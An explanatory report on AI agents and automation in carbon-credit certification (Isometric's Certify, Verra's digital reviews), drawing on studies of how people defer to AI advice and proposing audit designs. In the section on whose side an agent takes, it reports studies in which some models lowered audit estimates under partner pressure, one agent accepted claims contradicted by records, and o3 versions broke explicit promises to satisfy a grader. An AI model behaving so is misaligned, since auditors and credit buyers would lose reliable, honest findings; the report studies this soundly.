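VM0048 and VM0047 use satellite data to calculate credits, while certification platforms use software later, to check whether a developer's submission meets the registry's rules. Isometric, a registry that started with carbon removal, has built AI agents into its platform, Certify, and Verra is automating much of its own review. Both say projects now get through review faster. Their announcements contain no figures on how many undeserved credits the new checks have stopped.

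### How a project moves through Certify

Isometric introduced the main features of Certify between August 2025 and July 2026. A company that turns crop waste into biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil, would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company selects its protocol, which is Isometric's term for a methodology. As Isometric's *Project design* (2025) explains, Certify then generates a list of the documents and evidence the company must supply.
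2. The company writes its answers and attaches its files. Meanwhile an AI agent called Remi points out errors and missing evidence and explains how to fix them, as Sitarska describes in *Introducing Remi* (2026). The company decides what to change and when to submit.
3. Before an auditor opens the file, Certify searches it for gaps and reports them to the company. The company responds, and the software checks the responses against the protocol. Sitarska (2025), in *AI-assisted validation in Certify*, presents this as a way to save auditors routine work, and no auditor has to decide anything at this point.
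4. The auditor and Isometric's staff assess the submission and can ask for changes. Agents compare the evidence, flag discrepancies and, according to Isometric, "suggest solutions to auditors as they review". Remi summarises each document, in translation if the auditor doesn't read the language, a feature announced by Bikis (2026), in *One place for all project evidence*.
5. When the company reports its results, Certify fills in a draft of the verification report with the project's data, the evidence and the findings raised so far. The auditor completes it and writes the opinion, which is the audit's formal conclusion.

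People therefore make the formal decisions in the last two steps, but the software influences which decisions they face. Isometric's agents read all the evidence and pick out the cases that need an expert. If they compare 10,000 data points and flag 40, the auditor makes 40 decisions, and the other 9,960 data points pass because the software found nothing wrong with them. The auditor can catch an error that the agents missed only by also examining some of the unflagged data points.

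Another weakness is that both the company and the auditor use Remi. If Remi misinterprets a requirement, it may wrongly assess the company's evidence as sufficient and then repeat the error in its summary for the auditor. Auditors can still open the original document, but those who can't read Portuguese may have to rely on the translation. Two readings of a permit by the same agent are more likely to share a mistake than independent readings by two people, who can correct each other.

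It is unclear how much of the evidence the agents cover. In April 2026, Remi was available for "a growing set of requirements", so presumably not for all. Two months later, Jubbawy (2026) wrote in *Isometric raises $40M to bring agentic certification to the industrial economy* that auditors who used to spot-check the evidence "can now cover it all", and that work that had taken months now took hours. Patel (2026), in *Verification report templates, generated by Certify*, makes the more modest claim that auditors can write a report in days instead of weeks. The "hours" therefore probably refer to the agents' part of the work, not a whole audit.

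### What Verra automates

Most of Verra's automation consists of online forms, fixed rules and calculations, and Verra doesn't call it AI. Verra (2026) does list "AI-powered productivity tools" in its plans for the year. It says they should make reviews faster and more consistent, but doesn't explain what they do.

Since November 2025, Verra's reviewers have sent all their findings to auditors through an online hub instead of by email. Verra says the hub automates the rounds of questions and answers and shows everyone the current status. A tool for the whole review was due to follow from May 2026. Verra's *PACM, Article 6.2, & CORSIA* (2026), a set of webinar slides, divides the review into automated, system-assisted and human checks. Software also rejects incomplete submissions before they join the queue.

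Verra expects system assistance to be possible for most of these points, but the slides don't list which points belong in which group. Which points Verra automates matters more than the share it automates. Software could easily confirm that a developer has filled in every field, and it could help a reviewer compare the monitoring data with the calculation, but a person should judge additionality.

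Verra is also testing digital MRV, in which data from sensors, meters or satellites feed directly into the credit calculation. Verra's *Advancing Digital Solutions, Durability, & Jurisdictional REDD* (2026) lists pilots for carbon capture and storage, renewable electricity, electric vehicle charging, cookstoves and tree planting. Software checks the incoming data, calculates the credits and generates the reports, so reviewers can concentrate on exceptions. Verra approved the first credits from the pilots in February 2026, with some projects on monthly cycles, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first carbon credits under DMRV pilot for high-frequency issuances* (2026).

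Monthly issuance could limit the damage from a faulty meter, because a reviewer who notices the fault in February has only January's credits to correct. But if the software doesn't flag the fault, the error will pass every month. Frequent issuance also doesn't test whether a project is additional, so the developer of a non-additional solar farm will receive undeserved credits sooner.

### The case for automated checks

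The best argument for these tools is that software can check every record. Suppose a project has 1,000 delivery records, of which ten are false. An auditor who examines a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Software that reads all 1,000 and recognises 90% of the false ones would find nine. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine records, the auditor would have about 19 records to examine instead of 50, and almost half of them would be false. This works only if the false records differ from the genuine ones in a way the software can detect.

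Carbon projects do contain errors of this kind. *Offset project paperwork should be internally consistent. It's not* (Badgley and Chay, 2026) examines 74 projects in China that capture methane from pig manure. To show that they needed credits, the developers had to calculate how much extra revenue would make each project worthwhile. They calculated this once from the project's cash flow and once from how much the price of fertilizer, which the farms can sell, would have to rise. The two methods should give the same amount, but the results differed by more than 15% in 63% of the projects, and by as much as 100% in some.

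Other developers reported the same rate of return in the project description and the accompanying spreadsheet, but the cash flows behind it differed, so at least one of the two documents must be wrong. Most of the projects dated from after 2022, so outdated quality controls can't explain the errors. A simple program could have found all these errors before any credits were issued.

Software is also more consistent than human reviewers, and it can save auditors time. Patel reports that collecting and formatting data can take up to 40% of a verification, and quotes an analyst at the auditing firm Normec Verifavia who says Certify's templates have halved the time spent writing reports. If that work took 40 hours of a 100-hour audit, halving it would save 20 hours. The auditor could use that time to visit the site or question the baseline, or the firm could take on more clients, which is tempting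 when auditors are scarce.

Many people who make this case have an interest in it. Isometric wants developers to use its platform. *AI could double carbon project audit speed* (Carbon Pulse, 2025) quotes an executive at a New York firm as saying that AI could cut audit times by up to 50% "without compromising quality". The claim was about desk reviews, and the executive still considered human-led validation essential.

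The Integrity Council (ICVCM) working group on auditors had less reason to promote a product and was more cautious. It called digital and AI-enabled tools a "potential enabler" of more efficient audits and said they deserved further exploration, but it didn't claim to have evidence that they find more errors.

In a 2025 report, the Future Investment Initiative Institute, a Saudi-based nonprofit that advocates for AI, argues that AI could answer the main criticism of carbon markets by determining whether a project such as protecting a forest will really reduce emissions (Mulkern, 2025, *AI could strengthen the credibility of carbon markets, report says*, E&E News). But that depends on what would happen without the project, which an agent can't find out by reading the project's file more thoroughly.

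### What the speed figures measure

Verra has published two comparisons between its digital reviews and its traditional ones.

| | Digital | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Cookstove comparison** | | |
| Review time | 63 days | 163 days |
| Rounds of findings | 2 | 2 |
| Total findings | 9 | 11 |
| **Average for reviews** | | |
| From first findings to approval | 127 days | 169 days |
| Auditor's response time | 28 days | 38 days |

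The digital cookstove review took 63 days and the traditional one took 163, a 61% reduction, but Verra doesn't say how many projects it compared or how it chose them. Both figures are whole numbers, which suggests that it compared one project of each kind. By July 2026, Verra was presenting the same figures as general review times for digital and traditional projects, without mentioning cookstoves. The averages show a smaller reduction of about 25%.

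Even that gain isn't all due to automation. The averages start when Verra sends its first findings, so they exclude the time its staff spent producing them. Auditors responded ten days faster on average, which would account for 20 of the 42 days saved in a review with two rounds of findings. Verra also attributes the gain to several other changes, including dashboards, checklists, guidance for auditors and new risk levels for projects.

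The new risk levels could have affected the accuracy of reviews as well as their speed. Verra's staff review risky projects in more depth, so if Verra moved many projects to a lower risk level, reviews would become faster because staff examined less. The change could equally have directed more attention to the projects that needed it. Verra doesn't say whether most projects moved to a higher or lower level.

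Verra reports a review target about 70% faster than usual for the first frequent issuance in the digital MRV pilots, and notes that the review had no findings. A review without findings needs no replies or second round, so a fair comparison would use traditional reviews that also had no findings.

The drop from 11 findings to 9 is even harder to interpret, because the number of findings depends on two things:

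findings = problems in the file × share of problems that reviewers detect

With invented figures for the problems, a cleaner file and a weaker check give the same result:

| | Problems in the file | Share detected | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional review | 20 | 55% | 11 |
| Digital review of a cleaner file | 16 | 55% | 9 |
| Digital review with weaker checks | 20 | 45% | 9 |

Reviewers may be reporting fewer findings because Verra's software now rejects incomplete submissions before they reach a reviewer. But two equally careful reviews of similar projects could easily differ by two findings. The count also gives a missing signature the same weight as a baseline that doubles the number of credits.

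Judging accuracy requires knowing how many credits the reviewers refused, how many errors came to light after issuance, or how many known errors the software found in a test. Verra's slides and Isometric's announcements give none of these figures. Verra could test its automated checks on C-Quest's original cookstove submissions, since it knows which claims were false, and publish how many the checks flagged.

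Verra's two stated goals for project reviews in 2026 are also about speed. It wants to meet its own deadlines in 95% of cases and cut average review times by at least 20%. It hopes automation will free up its reviewers, but it cut its annual expenses by about a third in 2025. Review times alone can't show whether Verra used the hours saved to scrutinize projects more closely or to cut costs.

### How well language models read carbon documents

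Researchers have tested language models on carbon project documents, although not the models in Certify. *Scaling Species Diversity Analysis in Carbon Credit Projects with Large-Context LLMs* (Walkenhorst and McCormick, 2025) uses almost 149,000 pages of documents from 1,089 forest projects. The researchers asked two of Google's Gemini models which plant species each project would plant or manage. For 74 of the projects, experts also searched the documents by hand. The researchers then combined the experts' lists with the correct answers that only the models had found.

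| | Better model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Species found, average per project | 79% | 88% |
| Species found, out of all 1,241 | 51% | 92% |
| Answers that were correct, average per project | 89% | not measured |

The first two rows differ so much because the model found every species in projects with up to six, but often missed entries in large tables. For example, if it found all 4 species in one project and 24 of 96 in another, its average per project would be 62.5%, but it would have found only 28 of the 100 species overall.

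The model received the full text of each project's documents and still missed almost half of the species. Even if a platform truthfully says that its agents have read every page, they may have missed some items.

In 83% of its wrong answers, the model misread the role of a species that appeared in the documents. For example, one document mentioned eucalyptus only as a plant used in reflectivity measurements, but the model listed it as part of the project. In the other 17%, the model named a species that wasn't in the documents at all.

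The experts also missed 94 species that the models found, often because the name appeared in the text instead of a table. A model and an expert together would therefore do better than either alone, provided the expert still searches the document and doesn't just check the model's list.

The two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the best available, so current systems would probably make far fewer errors. But with the same instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the older model, averaging 60% per project compared with 79%, mainly because it interpreted the question more literally. Many documents on managed forests mention species without stating that the project will manage them. The experts inferred this from the context, while the newer model often left the species out. A registry that switches to a better model therefore has to repeat its tests.

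Stolz and Probst, in *Global networks of value capture in carbon credit projects*, tested a language model on a task that needs more interpretation. The model read 30 project descriptions, listed the organisations involved and classified what each one did. It found 156 of the 176 organisations that the researchers had identified, and named 30 others. The researchers agreed with each other about as closely. In ten of the descriptions, a second researcher found 49 of the 63 organisations that the first had listed.

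The model did slightly less well at classifying the organisations. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 between the model and the researchers, compared with 0.86 among the researchers themselves. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For organisations that provide carbon services, such as writing the project description, the model's kappa was only 0.60. Many of the disagreements arose because the documents were vague or the definition left room for interpretation.

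Both tests measured how well a model extracts information, but a model can extract a number accurately even when the number is false. Auditors have a harder job because they "must assess the credibility of judgments, assumptions and claims", according to a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*. Neither test shows whether a model can tell a reasonable baseline from an inflated one.

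*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) covers a task closer to an audit, in which a model had to verify what applicants had entered in about 7,000 fields across 200 applications. On average, 76% of the model's checks needed no human review, because the result was either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. With about 35 fields per application, a person would still have to check roughly eight.

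The reviewer may not know which eight. A false alarm at least makes someone look at the field, but a field with an error the model missed looks the same as a correct one. The 76% is therefore the most work the tool could save, and only if the reviewer has a reliable way to find the remaining 24%.

### Feedback before the audit

When Remi flags a missing laboratory certificate, an honest developer uploads it and everyone saves time. A project manager at Alcom, one of Isometric's customers, praised the "instant feedback" for reducing rounds of review. The chief executive of Nellie Technologies, another customer, said that Remi helped in "structuring responses to align with requirements" and that its suggestions often needed only light changes, but still considered expert oversight critical for more complex matters.

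Automated checks help dishonest developers as well as honest ones. Suppose a tool warns the developer of a pig farm project that the project's two revenue figures differ by 50%. An honest developer would look for the mistake and correct it, but a dishonest one would change one figure to match the other. Both files would then pass, and the tool would have helped the dishonest developer remove the only visible sign that something was wrong. Badgley and Chay see the same limit to automatic checks. After months with the documents, they still didn't know where the numbers came from, and they warn that double-checking can't help if the inputs are untrustworthy.

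Instant feedback also makes it cheap to try again. If a check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and each new version of the claim has the same independent chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of several versions passes is:

1 − 0.8^(number of versions)

The chance that at least one version passes is 20% for one version, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Repeated runs of the same software wouldn't be fully independent, which would lower the figures for five and ten versions. Specific feedback would raise them, because the developer would know what to change.

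Developers have always learned from auditors' questions, but an auditor sees each version of the file and may wonder why a number has changed. Software could preserve this safeguard. Certify, which checks submissions before the auditor does, keeps a timeline of the issues raised and resolved. The timeline would be more useful if it showed the original figures. Remi advises developers earlier, while they are still drafting, and Isometric's announcement doesn't mention any record of those drafts.

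How much a developer can learn from a check depends on its type. Registries have to publish their requirements, so a cheat learns little from a warning about a breach. C-Quest already knew that its stoves needed an efficiency of 25% when it submitted a false result just above that. Verra publishes checklists of the points its reviewers examine, and it plans to email developers the ten most common problems with their methodology and how to fix them. Honest developers need this kind of general advice.

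Warning developers about suspicious patterns would show any who are cheating which figures to make more ordinary. A registry could report missing documents to the developer at once but send suspicious patterns only to the auditor. Honest developers would then learn of some harmless errors later than they do now, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff.

Applicants can also use language models to write text that another model will score highly. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score companies' reports on their emissions targets and progress. They then told a model to make the answers look greener while keeping them accurate and within a set length. Comparing two companies' answers was more robust to this rewriting than giving each answer a number. The study tested corporate reports rather than carbon projects, but it suggests that wording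 alone can influence an automated judgement. Comparing a project with similar ones may be safer than scoring its file in isolation.

If meter readings go straight to Verra, the data connections in its pilots could make some claims harder to revise after a warning, because rewording a claim doesn't change the reading. Verra's slides describe "connected monitoring data" but not the route the data take.

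## What happens when people sign off machine-drafted findings

Certification platforms now show auditors findings drafted by software. Nobody appears to have published a trial of how this affects the accuracy of carbon audits, so the best evidence comes from courts, hospitals, software companies and financial auditing. In several of these settings, people were more accurate with an AI system's help, but often gave up a correct judgement when the system was wrong.

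### Debt cases that nobody contests

The closest parallel to a carbon audit may be a debt collection case in Los Angeles. The creditor supplies the documents, and only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff usually have to find any faults themselves. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 188 cases that creditors had won by default. In 4% of them, the court should have refused the judgment altogether.

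Researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends a conclusion and links it to the relevant passage or table in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students had to search through many pages, and there they made up to 62% fewer errors. Carbon auditors often do similar searches, such as finding the date of a permit.

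However, a reviewer can have high overall accuracy and still miss bad claims. If 4 of 100 files have a major defect, someone who approves all 100 is 96% accurate but catches none of the defects. For two of the seven requirements, the study's annotators had found no defects in any of the 188 cases. The results are therefore better evidence about speed and overall accuracy than about how many bad claims would still get through.

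People can also do well while rarely disagreeing with the machine. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers. The teams got 81.7% of the questions right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and the best AI answer available to each team was right about three quarters of the time. Deference did little harm because the AI systems were much better at the task than the people.

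### When the software is wrong

Two recent experiments with doctors measured what happens when AI advice contains errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

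In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Most of the harm occurred when a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer. In those cases, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up 15 of 23 times, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. But the pattern matters for carbon audits because a draft finding on a false claim may come with accurate citations, for example to a page in a forged survey.

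Experience makes reviewers less likely to defer to AI, but some still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. An auditor who has approved hundreds of good drafts would have even more reason to trust the next one.

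Time pressure may worsen the effects of wrong AI advice. In an experiment on pathologists' estimates of tumour cells, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a wrong one after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

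### A reviewer who sometimes defers

A simple model shows when a draft from an AI agent would help an auditor catch bad claims. Suppose the machine catches a share m of them, and a person working alone catches a share h. With the machine's draft in hand, the person accepts it without a real check in a share r of cases, and checks as carefully as before in the rest. Together they catch:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − (1 − r)h)

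The machine misses a share 1 − m of the bad claims, and the auditor catches (1 − r)h of those. Suppose an auditor working alone would catch 50% of bad claims (h = 0.5) but defers to the machine in 80% of cases (r = 0.8). That auditor catches only 10% of what the machine misses. If the machine catches 60% of bad claims, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 64%, which is better than the auditor alone. If the machine catches only 30%, together they catch 37%, which is worse than the auditor alone.

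The machine improves on the person alone only if m is greater than rh / (1 − (1 − r)h). The table keeps h at 50% and varies the deference.

| Share of cases in which the person defers | Joint rate, machine catches 30% | Joint rate, machine catches 60% | Machine catch rate needed to match the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 80% | 0% |
| 35% | 53% | 73% | 26% |
| 65% | 42% | 67% | 39% |
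| 80% | 37% | 64% | 44% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

The experiments give a rough idea of which rows are realistic. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and in 65% of those where a source seemed to support the AI. If the radiologists were always wrong when they deferred and otherwise as accurate as before, their results imply deference in 45% to 75% of cases. A deference rate of 80% is therefore pessimistic, but only slightly so for an inexperienced or overworked auditor.

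Estimates of m also vary widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. On these figures, whether AI helps or harms could depend on the choice of system. In an older experiment with consistent results, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), ChatGPT missed on average more than half of the defects that researchers had planted in computer code. Automated review did not increase the number of defects found compared with manual review.

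The formula assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. If the auditor with the better machine dismisses a quarter of them, the joint rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 49%, and the whole benefit disappears. This happens in practice. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, 227 radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI model that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight.

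Financial auditors can also be too sceptical of AI. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on how auditors respond to specialists' advice that relies on AI, and the researchers' article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) explains the consequences. Auditors who discounted good advice out of scepticism about AI were more willing to accept aggressive estimates from management. A registry therefore can't solve the problem by telling auditors to distrust AI.

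### When both make the same mistake

The model also assumes that the machine's errors and the person's are independent, so the claims the machine misses are no harder than others for the person to catch. A well-made forgery would probably fool both. Suppose the machine catches 60% of bad claims, and the person catches 50% overall but only 10% of those the machine misses. Someone who checks every claim carefully would then raise the joint rate to 64%, instead of the 80% in the table. Someone who defers to the machine in 80% of cases would add less than one percentage point to its 60%.

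Adding a second AI system may help less than expected for the same reason. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI models used as judges made the same errors so often that they were worth about two independent votes. Litvak's results are more encouraging, since all the systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors. But that test did not count false alarms, and a pool of systems would probably raise more than a single system.

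In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Carbon documents can also mislead by omission. A checklist will reveal that a developer hasn't uploaded a required permit, but not that a forest's owner never intended to cut the trees, unless the rules require evidence of the owner's intentions.

A generous baseline that follows the methodology is the most serious shared error in carbon markets. The agent and the auditor would both approve it, so m, h and the joint catch rate are all zero, even if the auditor never defers.

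### Faster review, more bad credits

Even a better catch rate can let more bad credits through if the number of claims rises. Suppose a market has 100 bad claims a year and auditors catch half, so 50 pass. AI then makes reviews twice as fast, the market processes 200 bad claims, and the catch rate improves to 64%. Now 72 pass. If d is the old catch rate, keeping the number constant requires:

2 × (1 − new catch rate) = 1 − d, so new catch rate = (1 + d)/2

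If d is 50%, the new rate has to be 75%. An auditor who defers in 80% of cases would need a machine that catches 72% of bad claims on its own, slightly more than Litvak's best system caught.

A buyer might still see an improvement. If 10% of claims are bad and auditors approve all the good ones, the bad share of approved claims falls from 5.3% to 3.8% in this example. But the effect on the atmosphere depends more on the number of bad credits than on their share.

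It is unclear whether the volume of claims would double. The executive who told Carbon Pulse that AI could halve audit times also expected it to reduce backlogs. If faster audits only clear a backlog, bad credits are issued sooner, but there are no more of them in the long run. If a shortage of auditors has been keeping projects out of the market, faster audits would let more projects in and increase the total number of bad credits. The share of bad claims could also rise, because AI makes project documents cheaper to write.

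*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 programmers at a software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Within ten months, the average programmer was submitting 44 code changes a month instead of 21. The share of changes that someone later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer's workload roughly doubled, and the share of changes that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

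The steady revert rate offers carbon markets only weak reassurance. Programmers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, but an undeserved credit causes no failure that its buyer can see. Most programmers also want their code to work, whereas a carbon developer earns more from an exaggerated claim. He and colleagues caution that revert rates miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also estimate that reverts per programmer rose about 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times, so the number of reverts can grow even when the rate doesn't.

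The thinner review is more relevant, because auditors with twice as many files would face the same pressure, and it isn't limited to one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detectable AI use. Cleaner code may explain part of the decline, but the drop in the second group suggests that workload played a part, and not only trust in the software.

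### Whose side an agent takes

Human auditors may favour the developers who pay them. AI agents don't earn fees, but their training often rewards pleasing people, which can make them sycophantic (too ready to agree with a user). In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) tested whether this makes them lenient towards an audit client.

Nine AI models each acted for a senior associate auditing an invented manufacturer. In each case, management's figure for an item such as bad debts was $1.1 million lower than the auditors had expected. Documents supported only half of management's explanation, so the evidence pointed to a figure halfway between management's and the auditors'. After giving its estimate, each model received a message saying the estimate was too high or too low, with no new evidence.

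When the client's finance chief asked for a lower estimate, the agents lowered it in 2 of 371 trials. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the associate, the agents referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials. Wang contrasts these results with earlier studies, in which client pressure and career incentives mostly moved human auditors towards the client's position.

Pressure from inside the audit firm had more effect on some models. The six commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, lowered their estimates in only 10 of 538 trials when a partner or a colleague asked. Two smaller models that firms can run on their own computers usually lowered theirs when the partner asked, Gemma 4 31B in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. A carbon auditing firm might choose such a model to save money or keep client data private. If its partners wanted to keep a developer's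 business, the developer could influence the agent through them.

The test was fairly easy because the pressure was mild and the case files made it clear which half of the explanation had support. The evidence for a carbon baseline is rarely that clear. Wang also cites a less reassuring experiment, in which an agent assessing sales leads accepted a sales representative's claims in nearly every case, even though it had company records that contradicted them.

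Training can also teach an agent to satisfy whoever scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. They trained copies of each version on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave the copies programming tasks that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

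| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions were experimental, and no client or auditor was involved. In carbon audits, a vendor might train its agent on which findings auditors accepted or how satisfied developers were. An agent that learned to seek a high score would then drop the objections its users disliked, without anyone telling it to favour them. Training on cases with a known correct answer would reduce this risk.

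An agent that resists a client's direct request could still be swayed by documents written to impress an AI reviewer, so registries would need to test for that separately.

### How to get reviewers to check for themselves

Making auditors record their own judgement before they see the draft is an obvious way to reduce deference, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not significant. The average without AI was 75%. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so agreeing with it was usually right, and the trial therefore doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

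The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed. Judging first isn't a complete remedy, but it would let a registry compare each auditor's first judgement with the final one and measure how often the AI's draft changed it. The registry couldn't do this if auditors saw the draft at the start.

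The agent shouldn't see the auditor's judgement either. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Even so, in a sample of cases where the system had that answer, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An auditor who pastes a provisional conclusion into the software may get the same conclusion back and mistake it for a second opinion.

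Showing evidence without a verdict has stronger support. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The best results came when an AI system rated most of the sentences and people rated the 280 it was least confident about.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
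| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

When people saw only the search results and quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They relied on the AI too much when they also saw its rating, explanation and confidence. For a carbon audit, this would mean showing the auditor the permit page and the satellite image, but not the AI's verdict of "compliant". But the benefit may not last. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

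Sending only uncertain cases to people is riskier in an audit than in fact-checking. C-Quest's false survey forms matched its false spreadsheet, so an AI agent might well have been confident about them and never passed them to an auditor.

Auditors may also be more likely to act on a warning if they understand the test behind it. In *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) gave financial auditors a data test that had flagged a possible fraud. Those who had inherited the test were less likely to follow up than those who had helped develop it. Information about how colleagues had built the test, such as a short memo, reduced the difference. Carbon auditors who use a platform's checks are likewise relying on tests that other people developed.

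The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. If approving a draft finding takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, reviewers are more likely to defer to the draft. Requiring a reason for both would remove the imbalance in effort.

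Auditors may not choose the more careful arrangements. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), programmers at a Swedish company tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request, and they generally preferred to start with the AI's review. Platforms that compete on convenience would have little reason to hide the draft until auditors have formed their own judgments, unless registries required it.

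## Verification designs tested against the cases

In July 2026, a working group convened by the Integrity Council (ICVCM) published ten recommendations for better oversight of auditors. They range from auditors' training and duties to public reporting, and a few would make it harder for a developer to pressure an auditor. The group did not recommend that registries pay auditors, and it left AI tools to another group. The over-crediting cases are a rough test of its proposals and of more ambitious designs.

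### What the working group proposed

ICVCM's working group wants auditors to collect much of their fee before they reach an opinion, so that a developer can't withhold the money to get a more favorable opinion. If an audit costs $40,000 and the developer pays $36,000 up front, only $4,000 is left to withhold. But the developer can still give next year's audit to another firm, and the auditor would lose a $40,000 fee.

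Rotation would weaken that threat. The group suggests capping how many audits in a row a firm or an individual auditor may do for the same project or developer. But Gujarat's plants had to change audit firms every three years, and the firms still filed false reports. A strict cap could also leave projects without an auditor in regions where few are qualified.

The group also proposed stopping developers from changing auditors while findings remain open, publishing data on auditors' performance in a "non-punitive" way, and making auditors share responsibility for severe over-issuance. Not all participants supported every proposal.

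Participants discussed having registries pay auditors and thought either arrangement could work with enough safeguards. They opposed fixed fees, which might leave complex audits understaffed. Gujarat's auditors did much the same job at every plant, so one fee could cover the average cost. A carbon registry would probably have to base fees on the expected work.

A second working group, run with the World Bank, has since reported on digital tools. Its recommendations, summarised in ICVCM's *Market Modernisation, Transparency & Oversight*, include independent approval of tools before use and clearer accountability for their suppliers. ICVCM's *Digital MRV and Carbon Credit Integrity* (2026) reports a survey of 137 market participants in which 74% said it was unclear who was responsible for what, especially when a model or its data were wrong. Many respondents develop projects or supply digital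 services, so the sample may not represent the whole market.

### Auditors who work for the registry

The Isometric registry already chooses and pays the auditor itself, so the developer can't reward leniency with the next contract. According to Isometric's *Validation and verification*, accredited firms bid for each project, and the registry picks one based on experience, knowledge of the regulations and availability. The best evidence for separating developers from auditors in this way is still the Gujarat trial, where it was one of several changes that together cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

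A registry may have its own reason to be lenient. Verra charges 23 cents for each credit it issues, according to S&P Global, so 100,000 false credits would bring it $23,000. Isometric instead charges buyers a flat fee based on the size of their order, not on how many credits it issues, which removes the direct reward for approving too many. But Isometric still earns more when buyers order more, and it needs developers to supply those orders, who might leave a registry known for refusing credits.

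Isometric's fees, which include the auditor's costs, start at $5, $10 or $30 a tonne, depending on the type of project, and fall to $2 or $3 for the largest suppliers. May (2025) acknowledges in *Pricing at Isometric* that the registry is more expensive than others for some orders. Buyers of costly carbon removal may accept the higher fees, but a $5 fee would double the price of a $5 forest credit.

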